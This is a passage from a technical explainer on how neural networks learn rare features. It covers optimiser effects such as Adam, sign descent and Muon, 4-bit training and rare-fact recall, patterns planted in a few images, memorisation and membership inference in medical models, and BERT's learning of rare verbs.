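The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. With the default values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps and $v$ averages its square over roughly the last thousand. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight with the same gradient at every step moves by α each time, whatever the size of the gradient. After a long run of zeros, a single gradient moves the weight by about 3.2α on that step and by about 32α in total as $m$ decays.

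How much this helps a rare feature depends on the batch size. The table shows the ratio of how far the frequent feature's weight moves early in training to how far the rare feature's weight moves, assuming each example with the feature contributes a gradient of the same size.

| Batch size | Plain gradient descent | Adam, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | about 220 |
| 128 | 5,000 | about 9 |
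| Whole dataset | 5,000 | 1 |

At a batch size of 128, the rare feature appears about once in 78 steps, so the average of its squared gradients is about 1/78 of what it would be if the feature were in every batch. The square root of 1/78 is about 1/9, so each exposure moves the weight about nine times as far. When every step uses the whole dataset, both weights have a steady gradient and move equally fast.

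Adam makes this adjustment separately for each weight, so it helps most when a rare feature has weights of its own. If the weights that could detect a left-facing cow also respond to right-facing ones, the common pictures determine the running average, and the rare ones get little or no boost. Adam also enlarges small gradients from any source, including the private noise in Shen and colleagues' model. The cutoff in that model depends on whether the network learns the feature or the noise first, and speeding up both may not change the order.

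Kingma and Ba tested the idea on film reviews, using a linear classifier with one input for each of the 10,000 most frequent words. Each review contains few of these words, so the inputs are sparse. AdaGrad reduced the training loss much faster than gradient descent with momentum, and Adam matched AdaGrad. On handwritten digits, where the inputs are not sparse, Adam was about as fast as gradient descent with momentum, and both were faster than AdaGrad. The results fit the explanation, but Kingma and Ba did not report separately on rare and common words.

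### Rare words in a language model

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, did make that comparison. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. With gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was higher after 15,000 steps than before training. With Adam, the loss fell in every group. The rare item here is the token the model has to predict, not part of its input, although Kunstner and colleagues suspect that rare input words cause similar trouble.

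To check that frequency was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues created the same imbalance in images. They added 10,240 new classes to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by copying images and adding a small barcode in one corner. Each new class had five examples, while the ten original classes had about 5,000 each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps. So gradient descent can learn a class from five examples, but it struggled when other classes had a thousand times as many.

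The pattern also appeared in a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, thinned out so that class frequencies followed Zipf's law, and even in a linear model with random inputs unrelated to the labels. But when the inputs of different examples in the linear model were almost at right angles to one another, gradient descent learned each example independently, and the rare classes no longer lagged.

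Kunstner and colleagues then looked for the part of Adam responsible for the gap. The gap persisted when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of rare examples was not the cause. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped only a little. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount, did about as well as Adam. Multiplying the loss on rare classes by a larger factor also helped gradient descent.

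They prove the effect for a stripped-down case in which all examples of a class are identical and each class has its own input coordinate. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$, and let $z$ be the lead of its logit over the others. Once $z$ is large, the loss is about $e^{-z}$, leaving out constants, and so is the gradient on each example. In continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small, this gives:

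$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad \frac{dz}{dt} = \pi_k e^{-z} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{\pi_k t} \qquad\qquad \text{sign descent:}\quad \frac{dz}{dt} = c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{loss} \approx e^{-ct}$$

Gradient descent takes a thousand times as long to reach a given loss on a class that is a thousand times rarer, while sign descent takes the same time regardless of the class's frequency. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, since every class has its own weights, and that one very large step would solve the problem. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyses a related model without the continuous-time simplification.

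In both cases gradient descent eventually learns the rare classes. In one of the linear experiments, the loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value only after 1,000 steps, but by 10,000 steps the loss had fallen for every class. Adam therefore reduces the number of exposures a rare class needs within a limited training run, and these experiments give no evidence of a count below which gradient descent could never learn the class.

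### How the cost grows with the vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how long training takes when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Their model predicts the next word from the current one and is trained with squared loss. With gradient descent and a step size that suits the most frequent word, the error for the word of rank $k$ is multiplied by $1-1/k$ at each step, so that word takes about $k$ steps to learn.

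With $d$ words in the vocabulary, gradient descent needs about $\frac{1}{2}d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ if its step size suits the length of the run. For 32,000 words and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and about 200 for sign descent. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only for an infinitely large vocabulary, but measurements on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens came close to the predicted curves.

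Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent here. If frequencies fall off faster, as $1/k^2$, rare words make up too little of the text to matter for the average loss, and gradient descent needs no more steps for a large vocabulary than for a small one. Sign descent still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows, so it becomes the slower method.

### Small batches and other optimisers

Later experiments complicate this account. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that with large batches, gradient descent lagged behind Adam in every frequency group, most on rare tokens. With small batches and careful tuning, it did not lag, even though the text was just as imbalanced.

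The one-weight model suggests a reason. A batch gradient is an average, so a single exposure in a batch of 1,024 has only 1/1,024 of the influence it would have alone. The frequent feature prevents the step size from being raised enough to make up for this. At the step size of 2 used above, one exposure moves the rare weight less than 0.2% of the way to its target. When training on one example at a time, a step size of 0.1 moves it 10% of the way.

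Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, show that class imbalance is neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to outperform gradient descent. Adam did better on human DNA, where the model predicts only five symbols, which occur about equally often. Gradient descent could do better on a photograph dataset with 19,167 classes of very unequal size. With the number of training examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam. These results don't contradict Kunstner and colleagues' controlled comparisons, but a model trained with gradient descent in small batches may still learn rare words well.

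Another optimiser, Muon, addresses the problem of shared weights by treating a layer's gradient as a matrix, splitting it into directions at right angles and giving each the same strength. A frequent fact therefore cannot dominate the update just because its gradient is larger. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that both optimisers did well on the frequent items of a factual task, but Muon did better on the rare ones. They also prove that, in a one-layer linear model, Muon learns all facts at a similar rate however the model represents them. Adam's errors can differ widely between facts, depending on the representation.

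### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which chips do faster when each number uses fewer bits. The common BF16 format uses 16 bits per number, while Nvidia's NVFP4 uses four. Four bits allow only eight magnitudes, which are multiplied by a scale factor shared across each block of 16 numbers. Developers usually accept such a format if it barely changes the validation loss, the average loss on text held out from training. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models trained in such formats still learn rare facts as quickly.

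They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and wrote short biographies of them. They split the people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared once, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, up to 256. Each appearance was a new biography, with its sentences in random order and each sentence drawn from one of five templates. Training processed each biography once, so the number of occurrences equals the number of exposures. A fact counted as recalled if the model's top prediction after a prompt such as "[name] was born in" was the first token of the right answer.

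Lu and Zhang plotted recall against exposures, with each doubling taking up the same width, and measured how far the 4-bit curve lay to the right of the 16-bit one. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the gap in doublings at recall level $\ell$, the exposure multiplier is

$$m = 2^{\bar\Delta}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \text{mean of } \Delta_\ell \text{ over recall levels from 20\% to 80\%}$$

With a multiplier of 1.32, a fact that takes ten exposures in 16-bit training takes about thirteen in 4-bit training. The table shows the results for the 40M architecture. The last column compares the low-precision model with the 16-bit model at the earlier point in training when the 16-bit model had the same validation loss.

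| Format and training text | Multiplier, same amount of training | Multiplier, same validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, biographies only | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| NVFP4, biographies only | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| MXFP4 (a coarser 4-bit format), biographies only | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| NVFP4, biographies mixed into web text | 1.52 | 1.22 |

On the biographies alone, the final validation loss with NVFP4 was only 0.5% higher than with 16-bit training, and the 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.16 to 1.50. On the mixture, the loss was 2% higher and the interval is 1.35 to 1.71.

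The shift was about the same at every recall level on the mixture, but on biographies alone it fell from 1.38 at 30% recall to 1.26 at 70%. The gap in recall was largest where the curve was steepest. On biographies alone, this was at two to four exposures, where the 4-bit model's recall was 11 to 12 percentage points lower. For facts seen 32 times or more, the difference was within one point. On the mixture, neither model learned many facts from eight or fewer exposures, and the largest gap, 17 points, was at 32 exposures.

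Some of the gap comes from rounding during the test rather than from missing knowledge. When Lu and Zhang ran the finished 4-bit models with 16-bit multiplications, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30. The equal-loss figure for web text fell to 1.11, with an interval that includes 1. The evidence that 4-bit training slows learning is therefore strong when models are compared after equal amounts of training, but weaker when they are compared at equal loss.

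### Why the average loss hides rare facts

The validation loss barely reflects the difference because each fact is weighted by its frequency. In the biographies-only experiment, the nine groups contain the same number of facts, but the people seen 256 times supply half of the answers in the validation text. Those seen one, two or four times together supply 1.4%.

On these rarest facts, 4-bit training raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85, roughly halving the probability of the right answer. On facts seen 32 times or more, it raised the loss by at most 0.07, since both models had already learned them. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency. Including the sentence templates, which both models predict easily, lowers the average further. The validation text for the web-text mixture contains none of the invented people, so it cannot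 directly measure whether the model knows them.

The same arithmetic applies to any rare feature and any average over examples. In Kunstner and colleagues' language model, slow learning of rare words did show up in the average, because rare words together make up much of the text. A few rare facts about individual people make up too little of the text to affect the average much.

### Smaller steps and noisier steps

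Lu and Zhang traced part of the cost to the way Adam handles rounding errors. Applying 4-bit rounding only to the gradient computation gave a multiplier of 1.13 and raised the validation loss by just 0.1%. Adding random noise of the same size and shape to 16-bit gradients gave 1.11. Noise that averages to zero does not change the average gradient, but it does increase the average squared gradient, by which Adam scales its steps. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the divisor grows from $\sqrt{v}$ to $\sqrt{v+s^2}$, and the model needs more exposures to travel the same distance:

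$$m = \sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2}{v}}$$

This holds if the ratio $s^2/v$ is the same for every weight. Noise as strong as the gradient's ordinary variation would make each exposure count 71% as much as a normal one. The noise also enters $m_t$ and pushes the weights in random directions.

To separate the effect of smaller steps from that of random movement, Lu and Zhang computed every gradient twice, with and without noise, and used the noisy version in only one of Adam's two averages. They set the noise to twice the NVFP4 error to make the effects easier to measure. Noise in both averages gave a multiplier of 1.33. Noise only in $v$, which shrinks the steps, gave 1.10 and closely matched a 16-bit run with a correspondingly lower learning rate (the α in Adam's rule). This effect faded during training. Random movement accounted for the other two thirds of the increase, measured in doublings, and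 its effect lasted to the end of training. The interval for that share is wide, from 38% to 91%.

A higher learning rate should restore the lost step size. If smaller steps were the only problem, raising the learning rate would have cut the multiplier by about a quarter, but the multiplier was instead 1.08 times its previous value. Actual 4-bit training also has errors that do not average to zero, so the two-thirds figure may not apply to it.

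Lu and Zhang tested several remedies, which reduced the extra loss by a larger proportion than the extra exposures needed. Their adaptation of Nvidia's published training recipe removed 60% of the difference in loss on the biographies but 42% of the extra exposures, again measured in doublings. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not help with rare facts whose exposures all came before the switch. Rare facts that appeared only after the switch still showed about half of the deficit, so the earlier 4-bit training had left the model slower to learn new facts.

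These experiments were small. The three architectures, labelled 12M, 40M and 100M, had between 12.9 and 96.6 million parameters when trained on biographies alone, and no run used more than a billion tokens. Lu and Zhang emulated 4-bit arithmetic by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them at 32-bit precision. They tested recall only with sentence openings that had appeared in training. Nvidia has trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with a loss close to that of 8-bit training, but nobody knows whether the exposure multiplier is larger or smaller at that scale.

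## Can a network learn a feature from one to ten examples?

Experiments with planted patterns show that networks often learn rare features, even though most of the theories so far explain why training would neglect them. A network can learn a useless pattern from a handful of images among tens of thousands, and sometimes from a single one.

### Patterns planted in a few images

Yang and colleagues used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10. The first two have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit 0, and added a fixed pattern to some of its training images, varying the number from 0 to 5,000, or to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained five networks with different random seeds and computed the spurious score, the fraction of test images on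 which adding the pattern clearly raised the probability of the target class.

They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were random noise over the whole image, drawn once and kept fixed, with pixel values up to a quarter, a half or all of the brightness range. The last resembled the digit 1, so it overlapped with something the network needed for another class.

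With the strongest noise, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none, for all three datasets and both target classes tested. In some cases one image was enough. Three images are 0.005% of MNIST, but training made 70 passes over the data, so it used each image 70 times. The networks even learned to associate the pattern resembling a 1 with the digit 0.

The small marks had weaker effects. To compare patterns, Yang and colleagues measured the average distance between a test image with the pattern and the same image without it. On CIFAR-10 this distance was 0.84 for the weakest mark, 4.34 for the strongest mark and 23.2 for the strongest noise. Its correlation with the average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on only seven patterns. The noise patterns were also both stronger and more spread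 out than the marks, so the experiment does not separate the effects of strength and spread.

The spurious score detects changes in probability that may be too small to change the network's answer. It took more repetitions to produce wrong answers, and accuracy on test images carrying the pattern began to fall noticeably at around 10 to 100 altered training images. Strong noise also lowered accuracy in networks that had never trained on it, so the right baseline is the accuracy of networks trained with zero altered images.

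Sensitivity to the small marks depended on the type of network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, learned the strongest mark from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, needed slightly more. Deeper convolutional networks did not learn it at all, but Yang and colleagues trained those on CIFAR-10, so the different images may be part of the reason. Size did not explain the difference, since a network with 134 million parameters was slightly less affected than one with 270,000.

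Yang and colleagues found that the fully connected networks learned the small mark most readily, yet lost the least confidence when random pixels were blanked out. These networks still gave the correct digit an average probability of about 0.9 after losing half of the non-black pixels. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that a network which reacts strongly to a few pixels will also learn small marks more easily.

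The strongest noise pattern was hard to remove once a network had learned it. The researchers deleted the altered images and trained for another 70 passes on the rest, but the spurious scores stayed about the same. The one-weight model offers a simple explanation. A weight moves only when its feature appears, so training without the feature provides no gradient to undo what was learned.

### Natural backgrounds

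Because a block of random noise looks little like anything in an ordinary photograph, Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with NICO++, a collection of about 56,000 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and dim light. They removed every training image with a particular context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. For example, the only autumn pictures in the training set might show aeroplanes. After training, they counted how many autumn pictures of other objects the network labelled as aeroplanes.

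In five of nine such trials, ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, were enough for a statistically significant increase over networks trained on none. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one false positive in every two sets of nine trials, so five positives are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Results differed between pairings, and bicycles on grass, for instance, required 20 images to show the effect.

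Two things made the task easier. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it probably represented grass and dim light before it processed any of the ten images, and only had to connect an existing feature with a new label. The context also predicted the label perfectly, because no other object appeared in it. Ten autumn aeroplanes among hundreds of autumn pictures of other things would be a much weaker signal.

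### Why the curve rises so steeply near zero

Yang and colleagues explain the early rise with linear regression. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and an ordinary feature of length $u$ points in opposite directions in the two. A fraction $\gamma$ of the +1 class also carries a pattern of length $s$. Random variation has variance $\sigma_u^2$ in the directions of the ordinary feature and $\sigma_s^2$ in those of the pattern, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. When $\gamma$ is small, solving their equations for the change in output caused by adding the pattern gives

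$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{A}{A+u^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\gamma_{1/2}}, \qquad A=\sigma_u^2+\lambda, \qquad \gamma_{1/2}=\frac{2(\sigma_s^2+\lambda)}{s^2}$$

(The theorem as printed has the pattern's length in some places where the paper's own equations give the length of the ordinary feature.)

The second fraction sets how quickly the effect grows. The effect reaches half its maximum when the pattern's share of the class equals $\gamma_{1/2}$. Without weight decay, $\gamma_{1/2}$ is 2 divided by the signal-to-noise ratio $s^2/\sigma_s^2$, which compares the pattern's strength with the ordinary variation in the same pixels. The table applies the formula to a class of 6,000 images.

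| Signal-to-noise ratio | Images needed for half the maximum | Effect of 1 image | Effect of 10 images | Effect of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 0.1% of maximum | 1% | 8% |
| 500 | 24 | 4% | 29% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 45% | 89% | 99% |

The formula describes a smooth rise with no threshold, although Yang and colleagues call it a phase transition at zero. Each image adds less than the one before. If the signal-to-noise ratio is high, nearly all of the rise happens within the first few images, so it looks like a jump on a graph that runs to 5,000 images.

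The first fraction, which sets the maximum, is the average amount by which the model's output for the +1 class falls short of 1 when there is no pattern. If the ordinary feature predicts the label almost perfectly, the pattern has little error left to correct, and its effect stays small no matter how often it occurs. This is a mild form of the neglect described earlier, in which a common feature removes the gradient needed to learn a rare one.

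The formula assumes unlimited data, so its figures for one image are only a guide. In the experiments, faint marks had much less effect than strong ones, whereas the formula predicts that without weight decay even the faintest mark has its full effect from the first image. It predicts this because the paper models the small marks as patterns in pixels that otherwise never vary, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio infinite. One likely reason for the mismatch is that real training stops after a limited number of steps, and gradient descent learns a strong feature faster than a faint one.

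The theory suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the training images lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, and weight decay raises $\gamma_{1/2}$. In Yang and colleagues' networks, moderate amounts of either reduced the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it completely.

### One letter on one image

Hartley and Tsaftaris put a five-by-five-pixel letter A in the corner of a single randomly chosen MNIST image and trained a fully connected network on the whole set. They did this 15 times, and also trained 15 networks without the letter. Their score, which subtracts the effect of random patches, was above zero for 8 of the 15 networks trained with the letter and none of the 15 trained without it. If the letter made no difference, the probability that all eight positive scores would come from networks trained with it is about 1 in 900.

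The effects were mostly small. A follow-up, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022), compared the letter with random patches on images of the same class as the marked image. Hartley and Tsaftaris tried 100 different MNIST images as the marked image. In the case with the strongest response, the average probability of the class was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with a random patch.

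The follow-up also showed that the result depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order in which training processes the images. Hartley and Tsaftaris repeated the training with different seeds for each of 30 MNIST images, and the scores ranged from negative to positive. They suggest that the starting weights and image order determine whether the network uses the letter as a shortcut. Testing one trained network is therefore not enough for a feature that occurs once. It is more useful to measure how often the training procedure learns it.

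Hartley and colleagues made this count on more datasets. In three of them, the mark was again a letter A. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it was the name JOHN on one scan, with a black rectangle of the same size on every other scan. The last column gives the average rise in the probability of the correct label when the mark is present.

| Training images | Networks trained | Share that learned the mark | Average M score |
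|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

These percentages need some caution because, with many test images, even a tiny rise in probability can pass the significance test. A patch can also raise the probability in a network that never trained on it, and the table includes no such networks for comparison. The 8-to-0 result on MNIST came from a smaller experiment, but it is better evidence that one occurrence can be enough because it has both controls.

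### A rare value on an empty axis

To find out what makes a single occurrence stand out, Hartley and colleagues used "two moons", a simple dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The first two coordinates determine which crescent a point belongs to. They added a third coordinate, which was 0 for every training point except one, where it was 1. Of the 500 networks they trained on these data, 82.6% were more confident that a test point belonged to that one point's class when the test point's third coordinate was 1.

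They then added random noise to the third coordinate of the other points, so that the value 1 no longer stood out, and trained another 500 networks. The proportion fell to 41.4%, even though the single point was unchanged and still occurred only once.

This fits the role of the signal-to-noise ratio in the regression model. Hartley and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the name JOHN is easier to learn if no other scan shows a name.

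The drop may be even larger than measured. Changing the third coordinate moves a network's output in one direction or the other even if the network has learned nothing about the marked point, so some of the 41.4% probably responded in the right direction by chance.

In a separate set of 100 runs on two moons, about 40% of the networks already responded to the value after the first pass through the data. These networks learned it before they had fitted everything else, and the share rose with further training.

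### Why fitting rare examples can improve accuracy

Networks learn these marks even though none of them helps with new data. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a good learning method may have to memorise some examples. As Hartley and Tsaftaris explain, when many kinds of example are individually rare, close to optimal accuracy can require memorising rare and atypical ones.

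Suppose that photographs of cows and non-cows include 1,000 unusual kinds, each making up 1 in 20,000 of all photographs. In a training set of 20,000, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once. Those 368 kinds make up 1.8% of new photographs. A network that ignores the single examples has to guess on these photographs and gets half of them right. A network that learns from the examples could get all of these photographs right, which would raise its overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

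The training set will also contain oddities that never recur, such as a photograph taken through a smeared lens. During training, a network cannot distinguish these from the only example of a real kind, because each occurs once. Fitting an oddity usually does little harm, since few new photographs resemble it, but ignoring a real kind lowers accuracy. The best policy is therefore to fit both, so the network also learns oddities such as a letter in the corner of one digit.

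Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on image datasets. As Hartley and Tsaftaris report, memorised examples strongly influenced the networks' predictions for atypical test images that looked similar to them. This supports the argument, because memorising an example helps only if the network uses a feature that recurs in other examples of its kind, unlike the fence post beside a left-facing cow.

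The argument is about what an ideal learner should do when data have a long tail. It does not show that gradient descent does this. Shen and colleagues' theory describes a case in which gradient descent fits the rare examples but does not learn the feature they share.

### Rare patients are easier to identify

Medical data show the same tendency without any planted features. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studies membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out from a model's predictions whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This is possible because models are often slightly more confident on records they trained on.

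For each of seven datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. Each record was therefore in the training data of about half of the models. They compared the log-odds of the correct answer between the two groups of models and computed

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

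where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with or without the record, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker can only guess.

On average, attacks did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients they succeeded almost every time. Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 2.3 times as common among these records as in the whole dataset. In the mammogram data, mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common, although the models were predicting breast density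 and were not given the tumour findings.

Group size explains only part of this. Its correlation with over-representation was weak to moderate, and a group that makes up less than 20% of a large dataset can still have thousands of members. The measurements also concern whole records, so they show that a model depended on having trained on a particular mammogram, but not which feature the model learned from it.

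Knolle and colleagues see their results as support for Feldman's theory, partly because larger models were both more accurate and easier to attack. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients for whom the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with the largest. On CheXpert, attacks also succeeded more often against the largest models, but these were less accurate than smaller ones, so more memorisation did not bring better accuracy there.

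A later study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing that models learn features of individual people. The researchers trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on the same patients' later records. A change in the later predictions means that the model learned something about the patient that carries over to new data. They found such changes in all four datasets, including for some heart recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. When they divided the models at random instead, no record showed a significant change.

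How often this happened depended heavily on the type of model. In the emergency-department data, training on a patient's earlier records significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions by random forests, which combine many decision trees, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. A few predictions in the study moved by more than 70 percentage points, but most moved very little. When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records were more likely to miss it.

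### When does training learn a rare feature?

These results are compatible with the theories of neglect if the number of examples is only one of several things that matter. A plausible reading is that a network learns a rare feature when the feature is strong, stands out from the rest of the data and helps with an example that is otherwise hard, but ignores it when it is weak or when other details already give the right answer.

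Strength has the best support. In Shen and colleagues' model, as described earlier, a longer feature needs fewer occurrences. For a feature of length $\ell$ and private noise of length $\sigma$, the cutoff is roughly

$$k^{*} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\ell}\right)^{q}$$

A feature as long as the noise therefore needs to occur only about once, so the same theory that predicts neglect also predicts learning from one example. Yang and colleagues' strongest noise pattern is a good candidate for such a feature because it covers the whole image, unlike a faint mark in a corner.

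Gradient starvation also weakens as the rare feature gets stronger. In the simplified equations given earlier, a rare feature that is $r$ times as strong as the common one can contribute up to $\lambda r^2$ times as much to the log-odds, where $\lambda$ is its share of the class. At a share of 1%, a feature ten times as strong can contribute as much as the common one. A feature that appears in only one image in a class of 6,000 would have to be about 77 times as strong, far more than these experiments used. The simplified equations therefore overstate the gradient starvation of rare features in real networks.

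The optimiser may account for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. The equations describe plain gradient descent, whereas most of these experiments used Adam, which takes larger steps for weights that rarely receive a gradient. If a mark appears in a corner that is black in every other image, the weights for that corner receive a gradient almost only from the marked images. However, when Yang and colleagues compared the two optimisers directly, Adam made networks only slightly more susceptible.

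The two-moons test supports the second condition, that the feature must stand out. The third condition, about hard examples, has much weaker support. If a network learns a rare feature because it needs the feature to classify an example correctly, it should learn a letter more readily from an image that is hard to classify. Hartley and Tsaftaris expected this too. They ranked training images by self-influence, an estimate of how much the network has to learn from an image itself to classify it, and put the letter on the 15 highest-ranked and 15 lowest-ranked images, one at a time. On MNIST, self-influence correlated with the letter's score at 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found no strong correlation, and networks often learned the letter from very easy images.

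Part of this may be measurement error. Scores for the same image vary widely with the random seed, which weakens any correlation. Hartley and Tsaftaris also suspect that self-influence poorly predicts which images networks memorise in the more complex datasets. But Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They chose the images to alter at random, and their networks classified about 98% of MNIST test digits correctly, so most of the altered digits must have been easy, yet one to three of them were enough for a network to learn the feature.

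Timing is a better explanation. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so its error is large on easy and hard images alike. The network can learn a strong feature from that early gradient, before it learns the ordinary features that will later make the image easy. The two-moons networks that responded to the rare value after one pass are consistent with this. A weak feature takes longer to learn, and by then only the hard images still produce much of a gradient.

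The letter may also make an easy image hard. When Hartley and Tsaftaris added it to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence, that image's self-influence rose from $10^{-13}$ to 75,000. The self-influence of the highest-scoring image rose from 66,000 to the same value, so the easiest and hardest images produced equally large gradients once they had the letter. These are only two images, but the result suggests that an image's original difficulty matters little once it has a distinctive mark.

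The condition about hard examples should therefore apply mainly to features too weak for the network to learn early. An experiment could test this by putting marks of several strengths on both easy and hard images and training many networks for each combination. The difficulty of the image should strongly affect whether networks learn the faint marks, but have almost no effect for the strong ones. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hartley and Tsaftaris varied strength and difficulty together.

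## How many occurrences does a language model need to learn a word or a fact?

The patterns planted in images only had to raise the probability of one label. A language model has more to learn about a rare word, such as whether it is singular or plural, and a fact is useful only if the model can recall it when someone asks in new words. The strongest evidence on how many occurrences this takes comes from experiments in which researchers set the number. Many studies of facts instead estimate how often each fact occurred in existing text and compare that with the model's accuracy. These correlations are harder to interpret because frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways.

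### Verbs that occur 1 to 10,000 times

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, controlled how many times verbs appeared in the training data of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They then tested whether BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a sentence that begins "the section" and has a blank for the verb, it should prefer "adds" to "add". Each form has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, so BERT cannot use the final *s* as a clue. It has to learn whether a form is singular or plural from the sentences that contain it.

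Wei and colleagues used English Wikipedia, with 2.3 billion tokens, as the training text. They chose 60 verbs, deleted every sentence containing any of them, and put back enough sentences for each singular and each plural form to occur a fixed number of times. They trained a new model from scratch for each of nine counts. Many of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The isometry in the gulf markets santa catalina island", so only the subject indicated the correct verb form. The table shows the error rate on these sentences for subjects and verbs that never appeared together in training. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

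| Occurrences of each verb form | Wrong form preferred |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 3 | 48.9% |
| 10 | 45.1% |
| 30 | 30.8% |
| 100 | 23.7% |
| 300 | 22.8% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 3,000 | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% |

The error falls with each increase in the number of occurrences, and 60% of the total fall comes between 10 and 100 occurrences. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT needs 10 to 100 examples to infer whether a verb is singular or plural. In principle, one sentence would be enough, since anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is plural. BERT also saw each example many times, because training ran for four million steps, long enough for many passes through the text.

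A wrong answer could mean that BERT has not learned the agreement rule, or that it has learned the rule but not which form of a rare verb is singular. Wei and colleagues trained two probes to find out which. The subject probe predicts whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural verb from BERT's internal state at the blank. The verb probe predicts the verb's number from BERT's representation of the verb, with the subject blanked out. The subject probe did equally well regardless of the verb's frequency, while the verb probe made fewer errors on more frequent verbs. Their combined error was close to BERT's.

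The errors on rare verbs therefore seem to come from how BERT represents the verb, not from a failure to learn the agreement rule. Tests on unaltered Wikipedia text support this. BERT chose the wrong form in 17.6% of nonsense sentences whose subject and verb had never appeared together in training, and in 15.6% of those whose subject and verb had appeared together. A model that had only memorized pairs would have to guess on the new ones. BERT can learn the rule from thousands of common verbs, so a rare verb's own sentences only have to show whether the verb is singular or plural, though BERT still needs dozens of them to learn that.

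### A more frequent competing form

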